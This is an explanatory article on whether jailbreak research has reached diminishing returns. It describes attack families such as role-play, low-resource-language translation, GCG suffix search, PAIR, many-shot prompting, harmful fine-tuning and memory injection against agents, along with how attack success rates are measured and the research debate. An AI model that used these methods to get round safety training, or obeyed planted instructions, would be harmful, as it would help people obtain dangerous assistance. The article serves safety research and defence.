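# Whether research on jailbreak attacks has reached diminishing returns

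## What a jailbreak is and how attack papers measure success

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or harassment. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025) traces the word to iPhone owners who break into the operating system to get extra features. Since 2023 researchers have steadily published papers that present new jailbreaks or improve on old ones. People in the field disagree about whether another such paper adds much, and the answer depends partly on how safety training works and how the papers measure success.

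### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, picking up knowledge of chemistry, lock mechanisms, computer security and much else. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. For example, Rachel Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg that in April 2023 ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, on the grounds that doing so is illegal.

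*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to refuse harmful requests. Developers first show the model requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Under OpenAI's older scheme, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues call this brittle because the model learns to sort requests by the intent they seem to express. In their example, two questions ask for the same information about firing circuits for pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded question and refused the one that sounded malicious.

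For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to r = h × s, where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s is how well it follows the safety policy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A plainly dangerous answer gets zero reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little because it is unhelpful, so the model gets a higher reward by offering whatever safe help it can. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that also moves from bare refusals towards safe alternatives.

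Neither scheme deletes what the model learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Protections that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on data from which they had removed texts on potentially dangerous biology, and those models held out for up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject. An attacker has to teach these models the material, whereas a model that was only trained to refuse already knows it.

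Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology, where answers are easy to check, and then jailbroke the models. The best attacks recovered the answers with little or no loss of accuracy, so the models still had the knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, likewise treats safety fine-tuning as often suppressing abilities without removing them.

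### From users' prompts to research papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users got past its refusals the same day. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected their methods. People wrote these early jailbreaks by hand and traded them online. Alex Albert, then a computer science student, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could post prompts and vote on how well they worked. According to the Taipei Times (2023), Albert compared jailbreaking a model to unlocking the next level of a video game.

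Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) later surveyed this activity in *Do Anything Now*. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks from 803 user accounts among 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of those accounts posted a single jailbreak, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI was patching ChatGPT. After an update in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time, although modest rewording made the most effective ones work again.

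Academic work began with these amateur prompts. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested 78 prompts that were circulating by late April 2023, using 31,200 queries. In July, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an explanation for why such prompts worked and used it to design new attacks. The same month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm that generated jailbreaks without a human writer. Later papers now had a named method and a score to try to beat.

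### The main families of attack

The oldest family of jailbreaks is fictional framing, in which the attacker sets the request in a story or asks the model to play a character who has no rules. Its success varied widely between models even in 2023. Wei and colleagues found that one of the top-rated prompts on Jailbreak Chat succeeded on 75% of their requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3.

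Other attacks disguise the request by translating or encoding it, so that the model can still read it but its safety training doesn't trigger a refusal. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that requests in languages with little text online, such as Zulu, succeeded nearly half the time, compared with less than 1% in English. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that simple translation no longer worked on models from 2024 and 2025, but that conversations over several turns in such languages often did.

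Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for text to append to a request. It makes small substitutions in that text and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, since a model that has started to comply tends to continue. GCG needs access to the model's internals, so Zou and colleagues ran it on small open models and then tried the resulting text on closed ones. The text worked well on GPT-3.5 but succeeded only 2.1% of the time on Claude 2. Later papers have commonly used GCG as a baseline.

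Attackers can also use a model to write persuasive prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes PAIR, a 2023 attack in which one model rewrites the request and keeps revising it based on the target's replies, often finding a jailbreak within twenty attempts. The rewrites are in readable English and use devices such as invented scenarios and emotional appeals.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that fills a very long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. A handful of dialogues had no effect, but with enough of them, up to 256 in Anthropic's tests, the model followed the pattern, much as it learns harmless tasks from examples. Training the model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of dialogues the attack needed. Screening and modifying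 the prompt before it reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Retraining changes the model, so it requires access to either the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or a developer's fine-tuning service. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that a few hostile examples could undo safety training, and that ordinary, harmless data could also weaken it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a case in which fine-tuning on 340 examples removed GPT-4's safeguards.

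Attackers combine these methods freely. They now also apply them to agents, which are models that plan, use tools and keep a memory between tasks. The review by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) lists 116 distinct attacks, including some that plant instructions in an agent's stored memory or pass them from one agent to another.

### How an attack paper arrives at its figure

Most attack papers follow the same procedure. The researchers choose a set of forbidden requests, which the model ought to refuse. Many take them from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published alongside GCG and which includes 500 harmful instructions. They apply the attack to each request and send the result to the target model (the model under attack). A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, then marks each response as a success or a failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share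 of forbidden requests for which the judge records a success.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the procedure into symbols. Call the original request P and the attack τ, so that τ(P) is the altered request. The target model L returns a response R = L(τ(P)), and the judge J gives that response a 1 or a 0. In the simplest case, with one try at each of n requests,

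ASR = (J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)) / n.

The judge has to compare the response with P, the original request, because an attack can garble the request so badly that the model answers a different one. Wei and colleagues, who labelled their outputs by hand, had a separate "unclear" category for such responses. It would cover, for example, a response that explains how to make a bath bomb when the request was about a bomb.

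In a recent example, Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks using the first 50 instructions in AdvBench and had a language model decide whether each response gave meaningful help, such as specific methods or working code. Against an agent with no added defence, the attacks had an average success rate of 34%. The strongest, an automated search called AutoDAN, reached 76%.

Suppose researchers test an attack on 50 forbidden requests and the judge marks 40 responses as successes. The attack success rate is 40/50, or 80%. The same attack on the same target model could have produced a quite different rate with different requests, a different number of tries or a different judge.

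Mild requests can inflate an attack's success rate. If the model would have answered 10 of the 50 requests without an attack, and all 10 are among the 40 successes, then the attack succeeded on only 30 of the other 40 requests, or 75%. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the instructions before they applied any attack.

Allowing more tries raises the measured success rate. In repeated sampling, researchers ask the model the same question many times and count the attack as a success if any attempt works. If half of the 10 failures in the example succeed on a later attempt, the rate becomes 45/50, or 90%. Trying several versions of an attack has a similar effect. Zou and colleagues got past GPT-3.5 on 47.4% of requests with one piece of added text, and on 86.6% when they tried several pieces and counted a request as a success if any of them worked.

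The choice of judge can change the success rate the most. Many early papers used keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the phrases it checked for, including several forms of apology, and an incoherent reply that avoided them would count as a success. If a stricter judge rejected 15 of the 40 successes in the example as empty or off-topic, the rate would fall to 25/50, or 50%.

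### What "diminishing returns" means

In economics, returns diminish when each unit of effort adds less than the one before, even if the total keeps rising. Here, the unit of effort is an attack paper, and the return is what it adds to knowledge of how safeguards fail or to the protection of the systems people use. Rando complains of diminishing returns in this sense, saying that many papers take a method everyone knows works on certain models and show that a variation works 5% more often.

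Research on jailbreaks can reach diminishing returns while jailbreaks still work. Rando says that systems have become more robust in practice, but that all of them "have been broken in some way or another". The figures from Mia and colleagues also suggest that jailbreaks still work. *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter item, describes an automated attack that succeeded on 53% of harmful goals with GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method.

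An attack success rate therefore cannot show on its own whether the research has reached diminishing returns. It measures how often an attack gets past a particular target, but a paper's value depends on what readers could not have learned from earlier papers. Developers would learn more from an attack that exposes an unsuspected fault, even if it seldom works, than from one that works nine times in ten but only confirms a weakness researchers described in 2023.

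## The main views on whether new attack papers are worth writing

The researchers in this debate agree that jailbreaks work and that somebody has to look for them. They disagree about what another academic paper adds and what its authors could have done instead. Some want most researchers to stop writing jailbreak papers. Others want researchers to keep studying attacks but work on different problems. Still others defend even small contributions, or want conferences to reward work on defences.

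### Rando's case against new jailbreak papers

Javier Rando's essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR included in its 2025 programme, compares jailbreak research to an ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers competed for years to get the highest accuracy. Rando argues that jailbreak researchers now compete on attack success rate in the same way, trying to raise it by a few points and learning little about why safeguards fail.

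Rando's essay treats refusal as a security feature and a jailbreak as a way of testing it. On this view, the early work was worthwhile because the first jailbreaks exposed a real vulnerability, and GCG and the methods that use one language model to attack another were new ways to exploit it at scale. As evidence that later refinements have added little, Rando points out that researchers still test defences with the original GCG rather than its improved successors. This is suggestive, but researchers also keep old baselines to compare new results with earlier ones.

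Rando says a jailbreak paper at a main conference should break a model or defence whose makers claim it is robust, using requests that the system should refuse under its own policy. Rando gives the example of Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. Attacks on models that nobody trained to resist them probably teach little about other systems.

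The paper should also avoid reusing a known weakness. Researchers already know that role-play and encodings can defeat refusals, so another fictional scenario or encoding adds little. Slightly changing a patched attack so that it works again also adds little, since patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. The essay's examples of something new include interventions on a model's internal activity rather than its input text. Finally, Rando encourages work on new threat models, meaning new assumptions about what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. These arise as companies release agents, or models that take in images as well as text. None of the essay's tests sets a minimum success rate.

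The rule against known weaknesses is the hardest to apply, because a reviewer has to decide when two attacks exploit the same weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this difficulty in *Position*, pointing out that an attacker could ask a model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker supplies. The output would be harmful, but the exercise would reveal nothing. Few people would call that a discovery, but there is no agreed standard for what counts as a valid or novel attack in less obvious cases.

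In the essay, Rando advises researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. The advice depends partly on what else they could work on. Rando thinks that jailbreaks have "a small probability of taking you somewhere meaningful", and directs readers to a research agenda with hundreds of other open problems in making AI systems behave as intended. Someone who thought those problems less tractable, or less suited to a small university group, could accept everything in the essay about jailbreak papers and still reject the advice.

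### The comparison with buffer overflows

Rando supports the advice with an example from computer security. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a region of memory than the region can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess can sometimes take over the program. According to Rando, "Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit" did not lead to hundreds of academic papers on further overflows. The important later contributions either found a fundamentally different way to exploit the problem or defended against it.

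His example of a new kind of exploit is the "return-into-libc" attack, which makes a program misuse code already in memory, so blocking code that the attacker adds does not stop it. The defences include stack canaries, which are marker values that a program checks for damage before it continues; address space layout randomisation, which puts code and data in unpredictable places; and control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program can jump next.

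The comparison holds well for variations on a known attack. Once engineers understood that programs weren't checking the length of their input, they could learn where to apply a fix from an overflow in another program, but nothing new about the cause. The same is true of a jailbreak that replaces one fictional scenario with another, provided both work for the same reason.

The essay simplifies the history, however. The Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet, exploited a buffer overflow in 1988, and "Smashing The Stack" was not published until 1996. The article was influential because it explained a known technique clearly. A jailbreak paper that did the same might be very useful, but it would not obviously pass a test that requires new vulnerabilities.

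An attack that uses a known technique can also expose unfamiliar mistakes. Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang, writing for the blog Computer Architecture Today in 2017, describe how researchers took control of cars' brakes and doors through components connected to the internet. The researchers used a buffer overflow, a well-known technique, but their attack showed that manufacturers had not separated the core controls from the connected parts, and newer vehicles have better security as a result. Rando welcomes work on new threat models in new kinds of product, and could reply that this was an example. The case still shows that the age of a technique is a poor guide to the value of a paper that uses it.

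The comparison is weakest for defences. Canaries and randomised addresses work because engineers know what an overflow does to memory and can say exactly what must not happen. Rando and colleagues explain that nobody can yet do this for jailbreaks, because "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker may submit any text. Developers can train a model on known attacks, add a separate classifier or make random changes to the input, but none of these lets them calculate how secure the system is. A researcher who switches from attacks to defences therefore has no well-understood mechanism to block, and still needs attacks to test whether a defence works.

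Security researchers also had ways to share routine findings outside journals. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how people in the late 1980s and 1990s shared vulnerabilities through email chains and online magazines such as Bugtraq. Many companies now run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities.

People who find jailbreaks have fewer options. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report them. Both companies' programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require a confidentiality agreement that prevents researchers from publishing without permission. Some of the incremental papers Rando objects to may exist because their authors had nowhere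 else to report a minor result.

### The "treading water" paper

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) share Rando's dislike of chasing scores but explain the problem differently. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, they warn that the field risks "treading water", working hard without meaningful progress, because its goals are vague and its results are hard to reproduce.

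The warning draws on a decade of research into image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In 2014 researchers reported that slight changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Many others proposed defences, but later evaluations found flaws in most of them, often using attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence broke more than 50 from leading conferences. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on benchmark numbers and too little attention to whether the evaluations were sound.

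Researchers on image classifiers could at least state their problem exactly. Schwinn and colleagues write it as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x).

Here x is the original input, f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, x̃ is one of them, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. δ* is the worst change in output that an attacker can cause. A successful attack gives a lower bound on δ*, since the worst case must be at least as bad as that attack, and a proof of robustness gives an upper bound. For an image classifier, C(x) might contain every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, and d might be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

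Researchers have not agreed on C or d for jailbreaks. C is hard to define because the attacker can write anything, so there is no natural limit on the altered inputs. Defining d requires settling what counts as harmful and how to treat borderline responses, such as one that agrees to help and then gives incorrect instructions. The lower bounds are also loose because automated search works less well on text than on images. In early 2025, skilled people were still better than programs at finding jailbreaks. A low attack success rate could therefore mean either that the model was robust or that the attack was poor.

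Schwinn and colleagues also complain that jailbreak benchmarks confuse what a model ought to do with whether it keeps doing it under attack. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, and those models will produce it without any attack. Differences in policy then appear in the benchmark results as differences in robustness.

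They propose choosing simpler problems. They suggest testing for something anyone can check, such as whether a model told never to use slurs can be made to use one. They also suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails to find it, the search method is at fault. They also don't need a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded.

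They would also like academics to focus on open models, which don't change between experiments, and to compare results on shared leaderboards. Companies could help by offering researchers fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period. Reviewers should discourage the use of attacks that have no public code.

This programme calls for stronger attacks, but not for fewer, because weak attacks make models look safer than they are. Rando's tests would exclude a paper whose only contribution was a more efficient search for a known weakness, but Schwinn and colleagues could welcome that paper if it demonstrated the improvement on a clean, reproducible task.

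The main objection they consider is that simple problems may have little to do with real attacks. Defences that protected image classifiers against tiny pixel changes sometimes failed when the colours or the weather in the picture changed. Similarly, people discovered that simply rephrasing a request could get past most of the leading language models of 2024, which automated attacks had missed. Deployed systems also include filters and monitoring that tests of the model alone leave out.

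Schwinn and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that models change so quickly that work on a simplified problem may soon be obsolete. The second is that language may give defenders an advantage they lacked with images, since a classifier can examine the meaning of both the request and the response. The paper presents its narrow tests as a complement to realistic ones, which partly answers the first objection, but someone would still have to do the messier, realistic work.

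Rando and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis independently. Their paper first appeared in February 2025 as "Adversarial ML problems are getting harder to solve and to evaluate". The ICML 2026 version has the blunter title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They accept at least two reasons for studying attacks, and ask researchers to say which one applies to their paper. If the aim is to find vulnerabilities in real systems, a demonstration can be valuable even when nobody can define harm precisely, as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems like those Schwinn and colleagues have in mind.

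### The defence of continued attack work

There are several arguments for continuing to write attack papers, and they support different kinds of paper. One, which some of Rando's colleagues raised as an objection, is that even incremental work enlarges the community and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer those researchers to work on more promising problems where possible, because their efforts would make more difference there. That answer is reasonable for an established researcher choosing between projects, but less persuasive for a student, who may learn a great deal by reproducing an attack and changing one part of it. Computer Architecture Today credits good attack papers with giving students enough detail to repeat the attack and see how a system works.

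The same post warns against expecting every paper to be a breakthrough, and calls the discovery of a completely new class of vulnerability very rare. It also values attacks that need less access or preparation than earlier ones, because more people could carry them out, and attacks that automate what used to take manual effort. On this view, a paper can be valuable without finding a new weakness or raising the success rate if it shows that an attack once limited to experts now takes little effort.

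Rando's essay also considers the objection that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work. If they are told to write only the jailbreak papers that matter, most will conclude that theirs do. Rando calls this a great point and suggests talking to colleagues and outside reviewers early in a project. This advice helps with bias, but it helps less if nobody can tell in advance which attacks will turn out to be useful.

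In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that an attack's success rate is a poor guide to its usefulness for defence. They measured how often ten categories of attack succeeded against a small open model, Llama-3-8B, with no added defence. For each category, they then put examples of the attack into the model's prompt as a defence and measured how much safer the model became. The rank correlation between attack success and safety improvement was 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but produced the second most useful defence. Automatically optimised text had the highest success rate but ranked seventh for usefulness.

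The experiment tested only one small model with one kind of defence, and with only ten categories the correlation could easily have been quite different. The result still gives people who defend attack research a reason not to dismiss an attack because of a modest score. It also gives Rando some support, since it suggests that the score most researchers try to raise is a poor measure of what their papers contribute.

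Zhou and colleagues also propose a way to credit each attack for what it adds to a collection. If v(P) is the safety that a developer obtains by using a set of attacks P to build a defence, then the value of attack a is the average of

v(P ∪ {a}) − v(P)

over every order in which the attacks could arrive, where P is the set of attacks that came before a. This is known as the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. Suppose that two attacks expose the same flaw, and that using either one, or both together, improves safety by 10 points. Each adds 10 points if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so each has a value of 5. Two attacks that expose different flaws would keep their full value. The calculation puts a number on redundancy, but a developer can only do it once the attacks exist.

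Another argument comes from computer security, where a single working example proves that a flaw exists. Hall and colleagues stress that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack that exposed it. Keeping quiet about the attack leaves the flaw for others to discover, while publishing it helps other designers avoid the same mistake. They add that describing an attack is not enough, and that security researchers generally expect a paper to offer some further insight or a way to reduce the risk. The argument is strong when a developer claims that a system is secure, because one counterexample refutes the claim, but much weaker when everyone already knows about the flaw.

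Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a more practical case. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Rando is more pessimistic about patches, but if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, even an unoriginal jailbreak can protect people if the developer learns of it. A private report would achieve that as well as a paper would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers report first and publish after the developer has had time to respond, so they are mainly defending the search for jailbreaks and only secondarily the writing of papers about them.

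Defences also need attackers to test them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr (2025) argues that developers usually test defences on fixed lists of harmful prompts or with weak automated methods, when they should test them against attackers who adapt to the defence. Rando would not disagree, since Rando's essay calls for high standards in defence work and its tests favour attacks on systems that claim to be robust. The disagreement is over how much of the current literature tests defences in this way.

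The last objection in the essay is that the field may be making progress. Rando attributes most of the improvement in practice to closed systems with many components, which outsiders find hard to examine. Someone who attributes it to years of attack and repair will want the attacks to continue. Rando answers that resistance to the worst possible attack remains an unsolved problem, and that secrecy makes it harder to tell whether scientific understanding has advanced.

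### Zhang's case for rewarding defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) criticises AI security as a whole for producing more work on attacks than on defences, and attributes this to what the field rewards. Zhang does not want fewer attack papers.

Much of the explanation is that attack papers have less to prove than defence papers. An attack paper claims that some input defeats a system, and one success on one version of one model is enough to show this. A defence paper implicitly claims that no input will defeat the system, across many models and against attackers who adapt, and that the system will remain fast and useful. Experiments cannot fully establish that claim, and a single later attack can disprove it. Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, which makes the threats look more severe than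 they are in practice.

Every new model or interface also gives attack researchers another target, and they can present a known technique applied to it as a contribution. Attack papers are easier to write up than defence papers, because a trusted system that turns out to be vulnerable makes a clearer story than a defence that withstood every attack its authors tried. Attack papers can also do more for a researcher's reputation, since people may value the discovery of a flaw as an insight long after the attack has stopped working but tend to regard a defence as a temporary repair.

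Defending against an attack can also take more resources than carrying it out. Zhang gives the example of attacks that extract a neural network by measuring physical signals from the hardware it runs on. A laboratory can mount such an attack with fairly accessible equipment, but protecting against it may mean redesigning the hardware. University researchers are better placed to demonstrate the problem than to build and maintain the solution.

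Companies build defences but often keep the details private, so many defences do not appear in papers. Zhang recognises that the published record may therefore exaggerate the imbalance between attacks and defences.

Zhang considers the objection that a young field should emphasise attacks, because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and defences built too early may be weak or misleading. Zhang accepts this for some areas but doubts that it applies to the whole field, because the gap between attack and defence papers widened during the years of fastest growth, when a temporary period of exploration should have been giving way to work on defences. Zhang's examples of mature areas are altered images that fool classifiers, attacks that work out whether a given record was in a model's training data, and attempts to copy a model. Zhang does not list jailbreaks,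 and whether they belong with these areas depends on how well researchers now understand the ways in which safety training fails.

The other objection is that defences exist but organisations struggle to use them, because they slow a system down, cost too much or require hardware changes, and more papers would not help with that. Zhang largely accepts this and widens the proposal to include deployment engineering, benchmark maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang thinks public research would still be necessary, because private practice does not produce knowledge that everyone can examine and build on.

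Zhang does not say which incentives would work. This is a serious gap because Rando and Schwinn and colleagues want to keep the high standard of proof that discourages defence papers. Without such a standard, researchers published dozens of defences for image classifiers that failed under proper testing. Zhang also asks for more realistic evaluation of defences, so the proposal is not simply to lower the standard. A conference that followed the proposal would need to reward partial protection while requiring authors to state exactly what they had protected against.

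### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about priorities, such as how to weigh a student's training against choosing a better problem, but much of it depends on questions that evidence could help settle.

Rando's advice assumes that most new attack papers revisit weaknesses researchers already know about. The advice is much weaker if attacks that look alike often exploit different faults. Checking this requires a way to compare attacks by why they work as well as by what they look like.

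It is also unclear whether the reported improvements are real. Rando complains that the gains are small, whereas Schwinn and colleagues doubt that the field can measure them reliably. A new attack might no longer beat the old one if both were tested on the same requests, with the same number of tries and a stricter judge.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat jailbreaks as an urgent danger because a model might help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. That danger depends partly on how often a jailbroken model's answers are accurate and detailed enough to help. A model can stop refusing and still give bad advice, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise find it hard to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

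Defenders of small papers say that these papers build shared knowledge. The test of that claim is whether attacks have explained why safety training is brittle, and whether those explanations have led to better training or defences. Researchers could collect many successful prompts without understanding what the prompts have in common.

It remains unclear how far these findings apply to the systems people use, and whether developers use what the papers report to fix those systems. Academics often attack open models without surrounding safeguards, while companies add classifiers, monitoring and other safeguards that they can change at any time. An attack that works on an open model may therefore not reveal a weakness in a deployed system.

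## How many attack papers there are and how much in them is new

Rando complains that researchers keep writing jailbreak papers and that most of them repeat what earlier ones found. Several counts show that the literature is large, although their totals differ widely. The share that repeats earlier work is harder to measure.

### Counting the papers

One of the most recent counts comes from a September 2026 review by Mia and colleagues. They searched six databases for work from 2022 onwards, using terms such as "jailbreak attack" and "LLM agent", then followed citations to and from influential papers. They found 271 candidate works on attacks and 88 on defence. After removing duplicates and off-topic work, they kept 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. The drop does not measure how many papers were unoriginal, since some could have been removed only for being off-topic.

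The total depends on what reviewers count as a jailbreak, and they can reasonably disagree about that. Mia and colleagues include attacks on an agent's planning, memory and tools, which reviews of chatbots leave out. They count prompt injection only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

The count also depends on the search method. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found 258 jailbreak papers published between ChatGPT's release and 1 November 2024. That is more than twice the 116 attacks that Mia and colleagues kept from a search running to August 2026. The figure is higher because it counts papers rather than distinct methods and includes jailbreak work other than attacks. Chu and colleagues first tried searching by keyword, but for hallucination, another topic in their study,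 this returned about 37,100 papers, most of which mentioned the subject only as background. They also had to guard against including papers about jailbreaking iPhones. They then took most of their papers from four reading lists that volunteers maintain by hand, which favour well-known work.

For *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) selected papers by keyword alone. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that mentioned language models, one of several kinds of attack, and either security or vulnerabilities. After removing 65 duplicates, they had 410 papers, nearly all from 2022 to 2025. This figure is not a reliable count of jailbreak papers, because the search also covered attacks such as prompt injection and the extraction of private training data, and it left out papers that exist only as preprints.

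Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of jailbreak papers alone. The closest available count is Singh and Gupta's chart of their wider set of papers, which rises steeply from 2023 to 2025. They calculate average growth of 114% a year, but that average starts from a handful of papers in 2022, so it is a poor guide to the current pace.

A reading list gives a rough idea of the growth since then. CryptoAILab's *Awesome-LM-SSP*, a list of papers on the safety, security and privacy of large models, had 167 entries under "jailbreak" in the middle of 2024 (*Awesome LM SSP*, 2024) and 530 by about early 2026. The category roughly tripled in less than two years, though it includes defences and also grows when someone adds an older paper. The whole list grew almost as fast, from 831 papers to 2,352, so the share filed under jailbreaks rose only from 20% to 23%. This suggests that jailbreak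 research has expanded along with related research rather than displacing it.

Even that share depends on how people count. Using data from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, Chu and colleagues report nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Their 258 jailbreak papers would be about 0.5% of that total. This figure is lower than 23% mostly because it compares a hand-picked collection with an automated one.

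The literature is large enough to have prompted many reviews. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, covers 198 works that propose attacks or defences and draws on 81 earlier reviews and similar studies.

### Attacks compared with defences

Mia and colleagues' candidates included about three works on attacks for every one on defence, and the distinct methods they kept included 1.8 attacks for every defence. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also concludes that work on defence lags far behind.

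Zhang, who wants the field to reward defences more, compared the number of attack and defence papers across AI security as a whole. Zhang took the papers cited in 16 reviews from leading security and privacy conferences, removed duplicates, and classified the rest by their main contribution. This gave 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and could compute a ratio for 15 of them, which averaged 2.15 attack papers for each defence paper.

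The second figure looks much worse than the first partly because averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. Suppose one survey cites five attacks for every defence and another of the same size cites five defences for every attack. Together they cite equal numbers of each, but their ratios average (5 + 0.2)/2 = 2.6. Zhang's 15 ratios ranged from 0.3 to 5.1. Zhang's average paper counts imply totals of about 878 attack papers and 557 defence papers across the 21 surveys, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

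The choice of reviews also affects the result. The reviews Zhang used cover subjects as varied as facial recognition, speech recognition and model theft. The most lopsided, on attacks that need no access to a model's internals, cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while a review of safeguards against jailbreaks cited more defence papers than attack papers. Reviewers who set out to survey a kind of attack will cite more attack papers. Reviews also take time to write, and Zhang warns that they under-represent work from after 2022, which includes nearly all the research on jailbreaks.

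Zhang found that the balance between attack and defence papers differs between security and AI venues. In the 16 reviews, papers from security venues split 189 to 90 in favour of attacks, or 2.1 to 1, while papers from AI venues split almost evenly, 332 to 297. Attack papers greatly outnumbered defence papers at the computer-vision conferences, but NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, four of the main machine-learning and AI conferences, each had slightly more defence papers. Zhang's complaint therefore fits security conferences better than the machine-learning conferences where Rando wants a higher bar for jailbreak papers.

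These ratios can't show whether the attack papers repeat one another. If there are ten attacks for each defence, those ten might exploit separate faults or all exploit the same one.

### A few families and many combinations

Reviewers who sort attacks by how they work find that most fall into a few groups. Xu and colleagues divide 34 attacks into seven categories, and 23 of the attacks fall into three of them. In one, attacks search for a prompt using signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. In another, a second language model writes the prompts. In the third, people design the strategies, such as persuasion or a misleading framing. Xu and colleagues complain that many of these human-designed prompts reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

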